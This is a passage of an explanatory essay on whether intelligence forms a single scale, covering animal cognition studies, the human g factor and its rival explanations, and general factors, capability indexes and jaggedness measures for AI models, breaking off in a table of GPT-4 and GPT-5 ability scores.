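Macphail's view is a useful warning against reading too much into a failed test, including tests of AI, but it seems too strong as a description of animals. A determined defender could explain away almost any run of failures, because there is always another contextual variable to try. Macphail also counted only general problem-solving as intelligence. He considers two kinds of bird that perform identically in the laboratory, though only one can learn songs, and concludes that they do not differ in intellect. Anybody who thinks that learning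 a song takes intelligence would conclude that they do.

Reviewers have since moved some way from his position. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) draws on work with birds to argue that species do differ in intelligence, and that some animals do more than learn associations. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species*, agree with Macphail that there are no differences in kind, but think there are differences in amount. They argue that the main difference is how far experimenters have to adjust a task before the animal can do it. This makes the need for adjustment, which Macphail treated as a nuisance, a way to measure differences between species. An animal that can solve almost any version of a problem is presumably more flexible than one that can solve only a carefully adjusted version.

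### Abilities that don't rise together

Species can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence only if a species that is ahead on one ability is usually ahead on the others too.

Among birds that store food, which species remembers best can depend on what it has to remember. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and lives on them through the winter. In 1995, Olson, Kamil and colleagues tested nutcrackers and three related seed-storing species on two memory tasks that differed only in what the bird had to remember. The nutcrackers did best at remembering locations, but pinyon jays and Mexican jays did better than the nutcrackers at remembering colours.

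Some of these birds seem to remember what they stored and how long ago, as well as where. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays store peanuts and wax worms. The jays prefer the worms, but the worms rot. Jays that had learned this searched for worms when they returned after 4 hours and for peanuts after 124 hours. The researchers had removed the food before the test, so the birds could not have been following a smell.

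In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) accept that specialized memories like these typically don't carry over to problems they did not evolve to solve, even though the review is otherwise sympathetic to the idea that animals have general intelligence.

The best-known case of an animal beating people is Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University. In a test described by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa in 2007, five numerals appeared at scattered positions on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% of trials right. At 210 milliseconds, barely long enough to move one's eyes, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed near 80%.

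Ayumu had practised far more than the students had. Two years later, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people who practised the task had matched his accuracy at the shortest exposure. So Ayumu was superhuman compared with beginners but human-level compared with trained players. Generalising from one chimpanzee is also risky, especially since Ayumu's mother did worse. Still, a chimpanzee can do about as well as a practised adult human on a demanding memory test, although nobody would call chimpanzees human-level overall.

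In another study from 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities was larger or figuring out how a tool works. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching.

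On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right on average, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged about 74%, and both kinds of ape about a third.

The children at least equalled the apes on both the physical and the social average, so no weighting of the two puts them behind. They have no lead over the chimpanzees if we count only physical tasks, but score about twice as high if we count only social ones. The comparison may also favour the children, since the person whose gaze they had to follow belonged to their own species. The experiment does show something about what sets people apart early in life, but two-year-olds are a very low human baseline, so it can't show how far below adults an ape would rank.

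### Evidence for something general

There is also substantial evidence for a general ability that operates alongside the special ones. The most relevant studies compare whole species. Burkart and colleagues describe an analysis by Robert Deaner and others that combined nine kinds of laboratory test across 24 groups of primates. A single general score for each group correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, and the great apes outperformed all the others.

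Simon Reader and colleagues collected reports of behaviour in 62 primate species, including how often they invent new behaviour, learn from one another, use tools, extract hidden food and deceive one another. One factor accounted for 65% of the variation between species. Species that scored high on this factor also tended to do well on Deaner's measure, and both measures rose with brain size. Laboratory tests and reports of natural behaviour would be unlikely to agree like this if there were no general ability behind them, so the results support the single-scale view among primates.

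That support depends partly on which animals a study includes. Burkart and colleagues explain that a general factor looks stronger when the sample ranges from lemur-like primates to great apes than when the species are similar. They also describe an analysis of 99 individuals from seven monkey and ape species, covering 17 tasks, that found no general factor. They suspect that noise in the individual scores hid it, which is plausible but hard to confirm. The choice of abilities also matters. Primates are known for tool use and deception, but other animals would do better on a list that included finding prey by echo or remembering thousands of places where food is buried.

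MacLean et al. (2014) tested self-control in 567 animals from 36 species, including non-primates. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes their two tasks. In the first, animals learned that food was always in one place, then watched an experimenter move it somewhere else. Animals that searched the old place failed. In the second, they learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder to get food from inside, and then faced a transparent one. Animals that reached straight for the visible food bumped into the cylinder and failed. Of the explanations the researchers compared, absolute brain size best predicted how well a species did.

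Brain size would be a good candidate for the scale if it tracked self-control across all animals, but most of the species were primates and other mammals, and other researchers found a less clear pattern when they looked more closely. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalyses the first task, in which an animal that guessed among the three cups would succeed a third of the time. Only monkeys and apes did reliably better than that. This looks more like a jump between them and the other animals than a gradual increase, though the comparison included only three species of bird and one of rodent, too few to say much about either group.

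Other birds then did very well on the cylinder task. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, three members of the crow family performed about as well as great apes, with brains a small fraction of the size. Absolute brain size therefore seems to be a poor guide to performance when we compare distantly related animals.

The two tasks may not measure what most people mean by self-control. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* distinguishes between holding back a useless movement, as the cylinder task requires, and turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. Great apes, crows and parrots are all unusually good at waiting for the larger reward. Yet parrots have done poorly on the cylinder task, so either an animal can be good at one kind of self-control and poor at the other, or the cylinder is a bad test for parrots.

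### A general factor within a species is a different thing

Many researchers have looked for general ability by testing individuals of one species to see whether those that do well on one task also do well on others. People show this pattern, which statisticians summarize as a general factor.

The best animal evidence comes from mice. A standard set of tests includes learning to fear a sound, telling odours apart and navigating a maze or a pool. According to Burkart and colleagues, a single factor typically accounts for 30% to 40% of the differences in mice's scores, close to the figure of about 40% in humans. Mice with high scores also did better on separate tests of reasoning, such as inferring what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out the familiar ones.

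Calm or energetic animals might do better at everything without being more intelligent, so one team took 21 further measurements from 43 mice, including running speed, balance and reactions to stress. General activity, physical ability and fear did not explain the factor. Mice that explored more did have higher scores, but drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their learning. These results make it hard to dismiss the factor as a side effect of temperament.

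Results for other animals vary. In a study of 99 chimpanzees, a general factor was about 53% heritable, and the results held when researchers retested 86 of the animals two years later. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) also report a general factor in pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. In *Waiting for a better possibility*, a study of the crow family, one factor accounts for 93.4% of the variation across five tasks, far more than in people. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* found no general factor in wild mice. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but describes it as only a statistical construct until further tests show what it represents.

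Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) tried to resolve these disagreements in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals* by combining 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive abilities. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.185 means that an animal that beats another on one task has about a 56% chance of beating it on a second, compared with 50% if the tasks were unrelated.

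This conflicts with the mouse results less than it seems to, because one factor can account for a third of the variation even when tasks correlate only weakly. If six tasks all correlated with one another at 0.185, one factor would account for about 32% of the variation, well within the range for mice. Even if the tasks did not correlate at all, it would account for 17%, because each task makes up a sixth of the total.

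The percentage can also mislead when animals that do well on one task tend to do worse on another. In *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, a study of pheasants, the correlations among four tasks were weak and some were negative, yet the leading factor accounts for 35% of the variation, similar to the mouse result. Birds that were good at telling objects apart by sight were, if anything, slightly worse at two of the other tasks.

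*An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) makes the broader objection stated in its title and also raises concerns about ranking species by cognitive ability. These are separate issues. Suppose that mice that are good at mazes are also good with odours, and that pigeons that remember colours well also remember places well. We could then rank the mice among themselves and the pigeons among themselves, but we still wouldn't know whether a clever mouse belongs above a clever pigeon. Even a very strong general factor within every species would not produce a ladder of species, so comparisons between species matter much more for the single-scale view.

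### What "subhuman" can mean for an animal

The labels "subhuman" and "superhuman" work for animals on a single task just as they do for machines. A chimpanzee is subhuman at following a person's gaze, at least compared with a two-year-old. A bat is superhuman at navigating by sonar, and a dog at following a scent. People who rank whole minds, such as Bostrom, can accept this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote him using bats as an example of superhuman performance in a narrow field.

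Sonar and smell are senses, and sensing alone isn't intelligence. A microphone can pick up sounds that nobody can hear, and it isn't intelligent at all. But a bat also has to turn echoes into the position of a moving insect, just as people have to turn patterns of light into objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that human vision takes very complex processing, and that leaving it out of intelligence would exclude a large part of most people's cognition. It would be odd to count this kind of processing in people but not in bats. Even if sonar and smell don't count as intelligence, the scrub jays' record of what they stored, where and when is clearly memory.

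Calling a whole animal subhuman would, in the strictest sense, mean that people are at least as good as it is at everything and better at something. This relation, called dominance, would settle the ranking without any argument about which abilities matter most. Bats and dogs don't meet this standard, and most other animals with a well-developed special sense wouldn't either, so it places them neither above nor below us.

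A looser meaning is that the animal can solve a much narrower range of problems than people can. Macphail thought this was clearly true of every non-human species, and it's hard to disagree. People do algebra, build boats and treat infections, often by using what others worked out before they were born. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object that this counts the tasks and environments that people happen to favour. We can't sense electric fields in water, for instance, and most of our plans would fail in the deep sea. The objection is fair for close comparisons, but people's range is so much broader than a honeybee's or a goldfish's that almost any reasonable way of counting would show it.

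A subhuman tier can make sense for animals if it means "less broadly capable than people", but there isn't much order within it. The primate studies give some reason to rank great apes above lemurs, but none to rank a chimpanzee above or below a raven. Those two perform about equally well on the cylinder task, and their lineages have been evolving separately for around 300 million years. A mind in this tier needn't be narrow, since apes and crows can both solve problems that their ancestors never met. Calling an AI system "subhuman" in this sense compares its breadth with ours, but doesn't show that it resembles any animal or ranks just below us.

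## Does a general factor of intelligence put people, or AI models, on one scale?

The case for a single scale of intelligence is strongest for people, whom researchers have tested far more thoroughly than any other species. In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as French and mathematics. Later researchers found the same pattern in tests of vocabulary, memory, reasoning and much else. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, meaning that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across a population.

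Spearman thought that every test drew on one general ability, which he called g, and on an ability specific to that test. If he was right, people differ mainly in how much g they have, and the single-scale view is roughly true of humans. More than a century later, the correlations between test scores are beyond serious doubt, but psychologists still disagree about what g is.

### How correlations become g

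The table gives the correlations between scores on four parts of a widely used adult intelligence test, taken by a sample of people in Scotland. In block design, people copy patterns with coloured blocks, and in digit span they repeat strings of digits. A correlation of 1 would mean that two scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean that knowing one score doesn't help predict the other.

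| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Block design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.48 | | |
| Block design | 0.45 | 0.44 | |
| Digit span | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

All six correlations are positive and average 0.44. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who outscores another on one of these tests has about a 64% chance of outscoring them on a second.

To reduce the four scores to one, a statistician can look for the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation among people. This sum is the first principal component. For this table it gives the four tests nearly equal weights and accounts for 58% of the variation. When a number of tests, K, all correlate with one another at the same level, r, there is a simple formula for its share:

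share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

With four tests and an average correlation of 0.44, this gives 58%. Four uncorrelated tests would give 25%, and four perfectly correlated tests would give 100%. Eleven tests with the same average correlation of 0.44 would give only 49%, so comparing shares from test batteries of different lengths is risky.

Factor analysis, which is closely related to this method, looks for what the tests have in common and sets aside what is specific to each. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in intelligence test scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

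The g factor doesn't depend much on who wrote the tests. Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that separately built batteries produce g factors that correlate with one another above 0.95, and that g predicts job performance, education and health. It works well as a rough scale for people, but about half of the variation lies outside it. Two people with the same g can therefore differ a great deal. For example, one may be better with words and the other with shapes.

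### What could produce the correlations?

A number can summarize many measurements without causing any of them. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate this by contrasting thermometers with economic indexes. If you take a set of cheap thermometers to different places, their readings will correlate because the temperature at each place causes all of them. An economic index also summarizes figures that tend to move together, but a rise in the index doesn't cause factories to hire more workers.

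Spearman believed g was a real quantity, like temperature. He thought it might be a kind of mental energy, and others have since suggested mental speed or brain efficiency. None of these proposals has won general acceptance, which van der Maas and colleagues consider the main weakness of the theory of g.

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that scores on different mental tests could all correlate positively (the positive manifold) without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 small processes, and how well one works is unrelated to how well any other works. Each test uses a random 50 of them, and a person's score is the sum of how well those 50 work. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, half of what each test uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Real tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. A factor analysis of the imaginary scores would find a strong g, even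 though no general ability produced them.

Critics of Thomson's theory point out that some very narrow tests are strongly related to g, although a narrow test should share few processes with the others. A newer version, process overlap theory, may explain this better. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that in this theory, tests use general-purpose processes more often than specialized ones. If a word puzzle and a maze both require you to control your attention, your scores on them will be related even if the two tasks share no other process.

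Van der Maas and colleagues favour a third explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more complicated arguments, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. The equations come from ecology, where they describe species that benefit one another. In the simplest case, each of two abilities settles at its own limit, which depends on genes and surroundings, plus a fraction of the other ability:

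reasoning = reasoning limit + 0.25 × vocabulary

vocabulary = vocabulary limit + 0.25 × reasoning

If both of Anna's limits are 10, both of her abilities settle at about 13.3. If Ben has the same vocabulary limit but a reasoning limit of 14, his reasoning settles at 17.6 and his vocabulary at 14.4. Ben knows more words than Anna only because he reasons better. Across many people whose two limits are unrelated, the two abilities would correlate at about 0.47, again close to the real figure.

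There is some direct evidence for mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about 18 months apart. People who started with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Mutualism explained these gains better than a single g did, but the study covered only two abilities. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that g is already stable from about age three, before abilities have had much time to strengthen each other. Van der Maas and a colleague dispute his reasoning.

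Correlation data alone can't settle the argument because, as van der Maas and colleagues point out, a simple version of mutualism and a simple version of Spearman's theory predict exactly the same correlations. More than one of the explanations may also be partly right. If g is a cause, ranking people by g orders them by how much they have of something real. If g is only a summary, the ranking is more like one of countries by an economic index, which can be useful but depends on what goes into the index.

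### Differences between people are not amounts inside them

A general factor of intelligence, or g, describes how the members of a group differ. A person's g score is a position within that group, not an amount of something, as weight is. If everyone on Earth were a copy of the same woman, their test scores would differ only by luck. Scores on different tests would then not correlate, so there would be no g, even though each copy would be as intelligent as the original.

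*Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes the usual theory of general intelligence as taking a pattern found between people and treating it as an ability within each of them. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested whether the same pattern appears within one person. They had 101 young adults do nine mental tasks on about 100 days over roughly six months. If g affected a person's performance from day to day, someone who did better than usual on one task should also have done better than usual on the other eight that day. They found that g was much less prominent within people than between them, and that the pattern varied from one person to the next.

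This shows that the structure of differences between people is a poor guide to how one mind is organized. It doesn't refute the idea that g is a cause, because a cause that differs between people but hardly changes from day to day, such as genes, wouldn't show up in the variation of one person's daily scores.

The general factor is an even poorer guide to a machine. In the Scottish sample, arithmetic and vocabulary correlate at 0.48, so a high arithmetic score is decent evidence that a person knows a lot of words. A calculator would get every sum right but couldn't define a word. Arithmetic is a sign of general ability in people because of how human minds develop, and a machine's abilities may not go together in the same way. The same problem arose with mice and pigeons, because a general factor within each species, however strong, can't rank a mouse against a pigeon.

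### General factors in AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac did this for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The final version of their paper uses results downloaded in March 2024 from a public website that listed 3,862 models. Many were near-copies of one another, and removing these left 591.

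The correlations among the 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, well above the human figure. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. At a correlation of 0.73, a model that beats another on one test has about a 76% chance of beating it on a second test.

Part of the difference from people comes from better measurement. Many of the tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, more than a person could answer without getting tired. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a good set of intelligence tests for people. None measured spatial ability, and three tests of factual knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so including all three was almost like counting one test three times. But these two reasons can't be the whole explanation, because even the verbal parts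 of human intelligence tests correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60.

Those results are now out of date, since the typical model in the sample was small even for its time. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) repeated the analysis with 156 models and ten current benchmarks. They again found a single general factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation.

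A strong general factor means that models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. This could be true even if all the models were bad at everything, so a general factor that explains 75% of the variance in scores is no evidence that AI has reached the human level. For this reason, Gignac and a colleague have proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the positive manifold itself, meaning the pattern of positive correlations between abilities, and not to a level of ability. Hardly anyone uses the term that way, but the proposal shows how much this meaning of "general" differs from the usual one.

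### Mixing old models with new ones

Suppose we test two old models and two new ones on mathematics and writing.

| Model | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 20 | 30 |
| Old B | 30 | 20 |
| New C | 70 | 80 |
| New D | 80 | 70 |

Within each generation, the model that is better at maths is worse at writing, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, the correlation is +0.92, and the first component accounts for 96% of the variation. The two abilities appear to be almost the same, although they are correlated only because the newer models are better at both.

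Both new models dominate both old ones, so a single scale ranks the generations correctly, and the high correlation isn't misleading in that respect. But the scale can't rank C against D, which is usually the comparison people want when they choose a model or report who is ahead.

Real samples of models span much wider gaps than this. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. But Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. One benchmark in its data covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

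Krakauer measured how much release date affects the first component. He collected scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in these scores. It accounted for 77% when he used only how far each model scored above or below what its release date predicted on each benchmark.

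A model's size can have the same effect as its date. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 once he removed the part of each score that size could predict. He argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size.

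The general factor still appears after both corrections. Even among models of the same age or size, those that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others. The corrected figures seem a fairer guide than the raw ones to how strongly AI abilities correlate, and they are less remarkable. Kearns's figure of 0.48 is about what psychologists find in people.

Kearns also doubts whether AI models form a population as people do. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the models in use change within months. Anyone can also upload hundreds of slightly altered copies of one model, as the 3,862 entries in Ilić and Gignac's data showed. A general factor found in one collection of models may therefore not hold for another.

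### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer thinks the general factor in AI has risen and fallen. He divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using the four benchmarks other than graduate-level science.

| Period | Models | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

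He suggests that companies at first all trained ever larger models on ever more text, so every ability improved together. They then specialized. Some built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and others concentrated on programming or tool use.

The story is plausible, but the last row is no evidence for it, because chance could easily produce 64% with only four models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, the first component reached about 64% one time in twenty, and it would do so more often with four models. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't run a significance test on this period.

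The earlier fall is better supported because it also appears with all five benchmarks, where the share drops from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that newer models being better at everything can't explain this, because each period is short. That argument is stronger for the second period, which lasted about six months, than for the first, which lasted about a year. The first includes both Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model with complete results, and GPT-4, which comes more than halfway up his scale. Mixing weak and strong models would have raised the first period's share. Haznitrama and colleagues more recently analysed 156 models and still found one dominant factor.

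Krakauer also argues for specialization from the correlations that remain after he removes the general component from the five-benchmark scores. Most are negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But a result like this is almost inevitable, whether or not there are real trade-offs. The general component is close to a plain average, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. If a model is above its own average on some tests, it has to be below it on others. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to be about −0.25.

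Scores in competition mathematics still correlated positively with scores in graduate-level science, and scores in school arithmetic still correlated positively with scores in programming. This suggests that there are smaller clusters of ability beneath the general factor, as there are in people.

### The choice of tests

Krakauer's 90% depends on his choice of benchmarks. When he added a sixth, a harder test of general knowledge, the first component accounted for 62% of the variation, though only nine models had complete results. Scores on the new test were almost unrelated to programming scores (a correlation of 0.04). Some of the drop may come from the smaller set of models, so it's hard to know how much the new test contributed.

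Haznitrama and colleagues tested AI models on Raven's matrices, a kind of puzzle that shows a grid of nine shapes with one missing and asks for the shape that completes the pattern. These puzzles are one of the best single measures of g in people. But the AI models' scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks.

With at most ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result is only a hint. If it holds up, AI models have a different general factor from people. A test that is excellent for measuring general ability in people could be nearly useless for measuring it in AI models, and vice versa. Finding a general factor in both groups would then not put them on one scale.

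The choice of tests can also change who comes first. Suppose model A scores 80 in programming and 40 in geography, and model B scores 50 and 60. A has the higher average, 60 to 55. If somebody splits the geography test into one on rivers and one on cities, and each model gets its old geography score on both, B leads by about 57 to 53.

### How one index joins many benchmarks

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best-known attempt to give every AI model a single score. It lets researchers compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the tests that could measure GPT-2 are useless for the latest models, and hardly any model has been run on both old and new tests.

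Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has one number for its capability and each benchmark has one for its difficulty, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A much more capable model should score close to 100%, and a much less capable one close to 0%. A computer then searches for the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores.

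Models that have taken more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. Suppose every slope is 1 and an older model scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. According to the formula, its capability is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is two units harder. If a newer model scores 50% on the hard test, its capability is one unit above the older model's. The formula also predicts that the newer model would score 88% on the easy test, which it hasn't taken.

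Ho and colleagues applied this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They acknowledge that the method assumes one number can capture a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case". They chose it because it is simple and they wanted to see whether it would work anyway.

The index predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also tracked the length of the software and reasoning tasks that models can complete, measured by how long people need for them, better than most individual benchmarks did. Some of this success comes from including both old and new models, since almost any two measures of progress will rise together over several years. The index is still useful because it can roughly predict how a model will do on a test it hasn't taken.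 These results don't show whether a one-unit gain means the same thing at the bottom and top of the index.

The prediction errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at programming and worse at a test of recognizing places from pictures, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of much the same data. The first component accounts for about half the variation and has a positive weight for every benchmark listed. The second component was only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at long tasks on a computer but poor at vision and very difficult mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

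Epoch AI offers two explanations for the much larger first component. Models could have one underlying ability, so that anything a company does to raise it makes the model better at everything. Or they could have many separate abilities that rise together only because customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Psychologists face the same question of whether a general factor causes test scores or only summarizes them. Unlike psychologists, AI developers can train a larger version of the same model and see what improves.

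That experiment partly supports the idea of a common cause, because larger models do better on a wide range of tasks that nobody trained them for individually. But in Kearns's data, model size accounted for 52% of the variation on a task about making humorous changes to names and only 12% on one about working out who is lying. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic worked hard on programming and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Companies also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if improving one ability improved all the others.

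### Putting people on the index

The index was built to compare AI models with one another. In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI added nine human groups as extra test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts, using published human scores on the same benchmarks.

The index's formula gives each test-taker one capability number, and whoever has the higher number should score higher on every benchmark, apart from noise. This is a tolerable approximation when comparing a 2019 model with a 2025 model. But most people score nearly perfectly on certain abstract visual puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. If a person beats a model on the puzzles and loses to it on the science questions, no pair of capability numbers can fit both results.

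The researchers could keep a single, consistent scale only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which removed much of what people are better at. When they put those benchmarks back and gave each test-taker four numbers instead of one, the new version was far better at predicting scores they had held back.

| Axis | Typical tests | The best AI models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
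| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, research-level mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects, long programming tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and school science | Unknown, because hardly anyone has given these tests to recent models |

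The positions predate the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November, and some would now be higher. The labels are also stronger than the tests justify. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, experts scored 81% and the best model 95%, while skilled people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers themselves think this axis has more to do with remembering facts across many fields than with doing science.

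The analysis also does not show that intelligence has exactly four axes. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks, or about six for each test-taker. At first, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to add two assumptions: that newer models in a family usually improve on older ones, and that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

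The assumption about experts also prevents the analysis from testing whether people themselves fit on one scale, because it treats a physicist as at least equal to a skilled generalist at everything, including tasks unrelated to physics. The case for more than one axis is much stronger because it doesn't depend on these assumptions. It requires only that people beat a model on one kind of test and lose to it on another.

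## How uneven are today's AI systems when measured against people?

Researchers use the word "jaggedness" for a mix of strengths and weaknesses that differs from the usual human one. The word caught on after a 2023 study of office work by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others, who found that how hard a task seemed to people was a poor guide to whether AI could do it.

People are uneven too. An excellent lawyer, for example, may be hopeless at reading maps. For this reason, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model with the average of many people. They call the model smooth if its high and low points match the human pattern. A system that was better or worse than people by the same margin at everything would also be perfectly smooth. A very jagged system could still be human-level on average.

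### A number for jaggedness

Morris and colleagues first work out how far a model is above or below the average person on each task. They measure the distance in standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely people's scores are spread:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

They illustrate this with two of Google's Gemini models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American mathematics contest for school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is an early set of the ARC Prize Foundation's visual puzzles.

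| Test | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 out of 15 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

If people's scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in about the top 3% of people at the mathematics and the bottom 16% at the puzzles. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of a model's z values. With only two tasks, this is half the gap between the two z values, which is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model performed better and, by this measure, was also more even.

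The example is only meant to explain the method, but it also shows two problems with it. The first is that the scores depend on which people the models are compared with. Students have to qualify for the AIME, so its average comes from unusually good young mathematicians, while the puzzle average comes from a broader group. Most adults would get hardly any AIME questions right. Comparing the models with them would raise both mathematics scores to 3, the limit that Morris and colleagues set so that one very large lead can't outweigh all the other scores. The indexes would then be about 2.0 and 1.3 instead of 1.50 and 0.91.

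The second problem is that the tests have a maximum score. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 13.20 out of 15 on the mathematics test, so its successor had far more room to improve on the puzzles. A model with full marks on both tests would have an index of about 0.47, however much its real abilities differed. Some of the apparent smoothing may therefore come from tests that have become too easy.

### A ten-part test borrowed from psychology

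Two tests cover too few abilities to describe a mind. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a summary of decades of research on human test scores. The model puts general ability at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

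Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a tenth of the marks. They then divided each tenth among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for working out a rule from examples, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule. These are the results for the two OpenAI models they scored:

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
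|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
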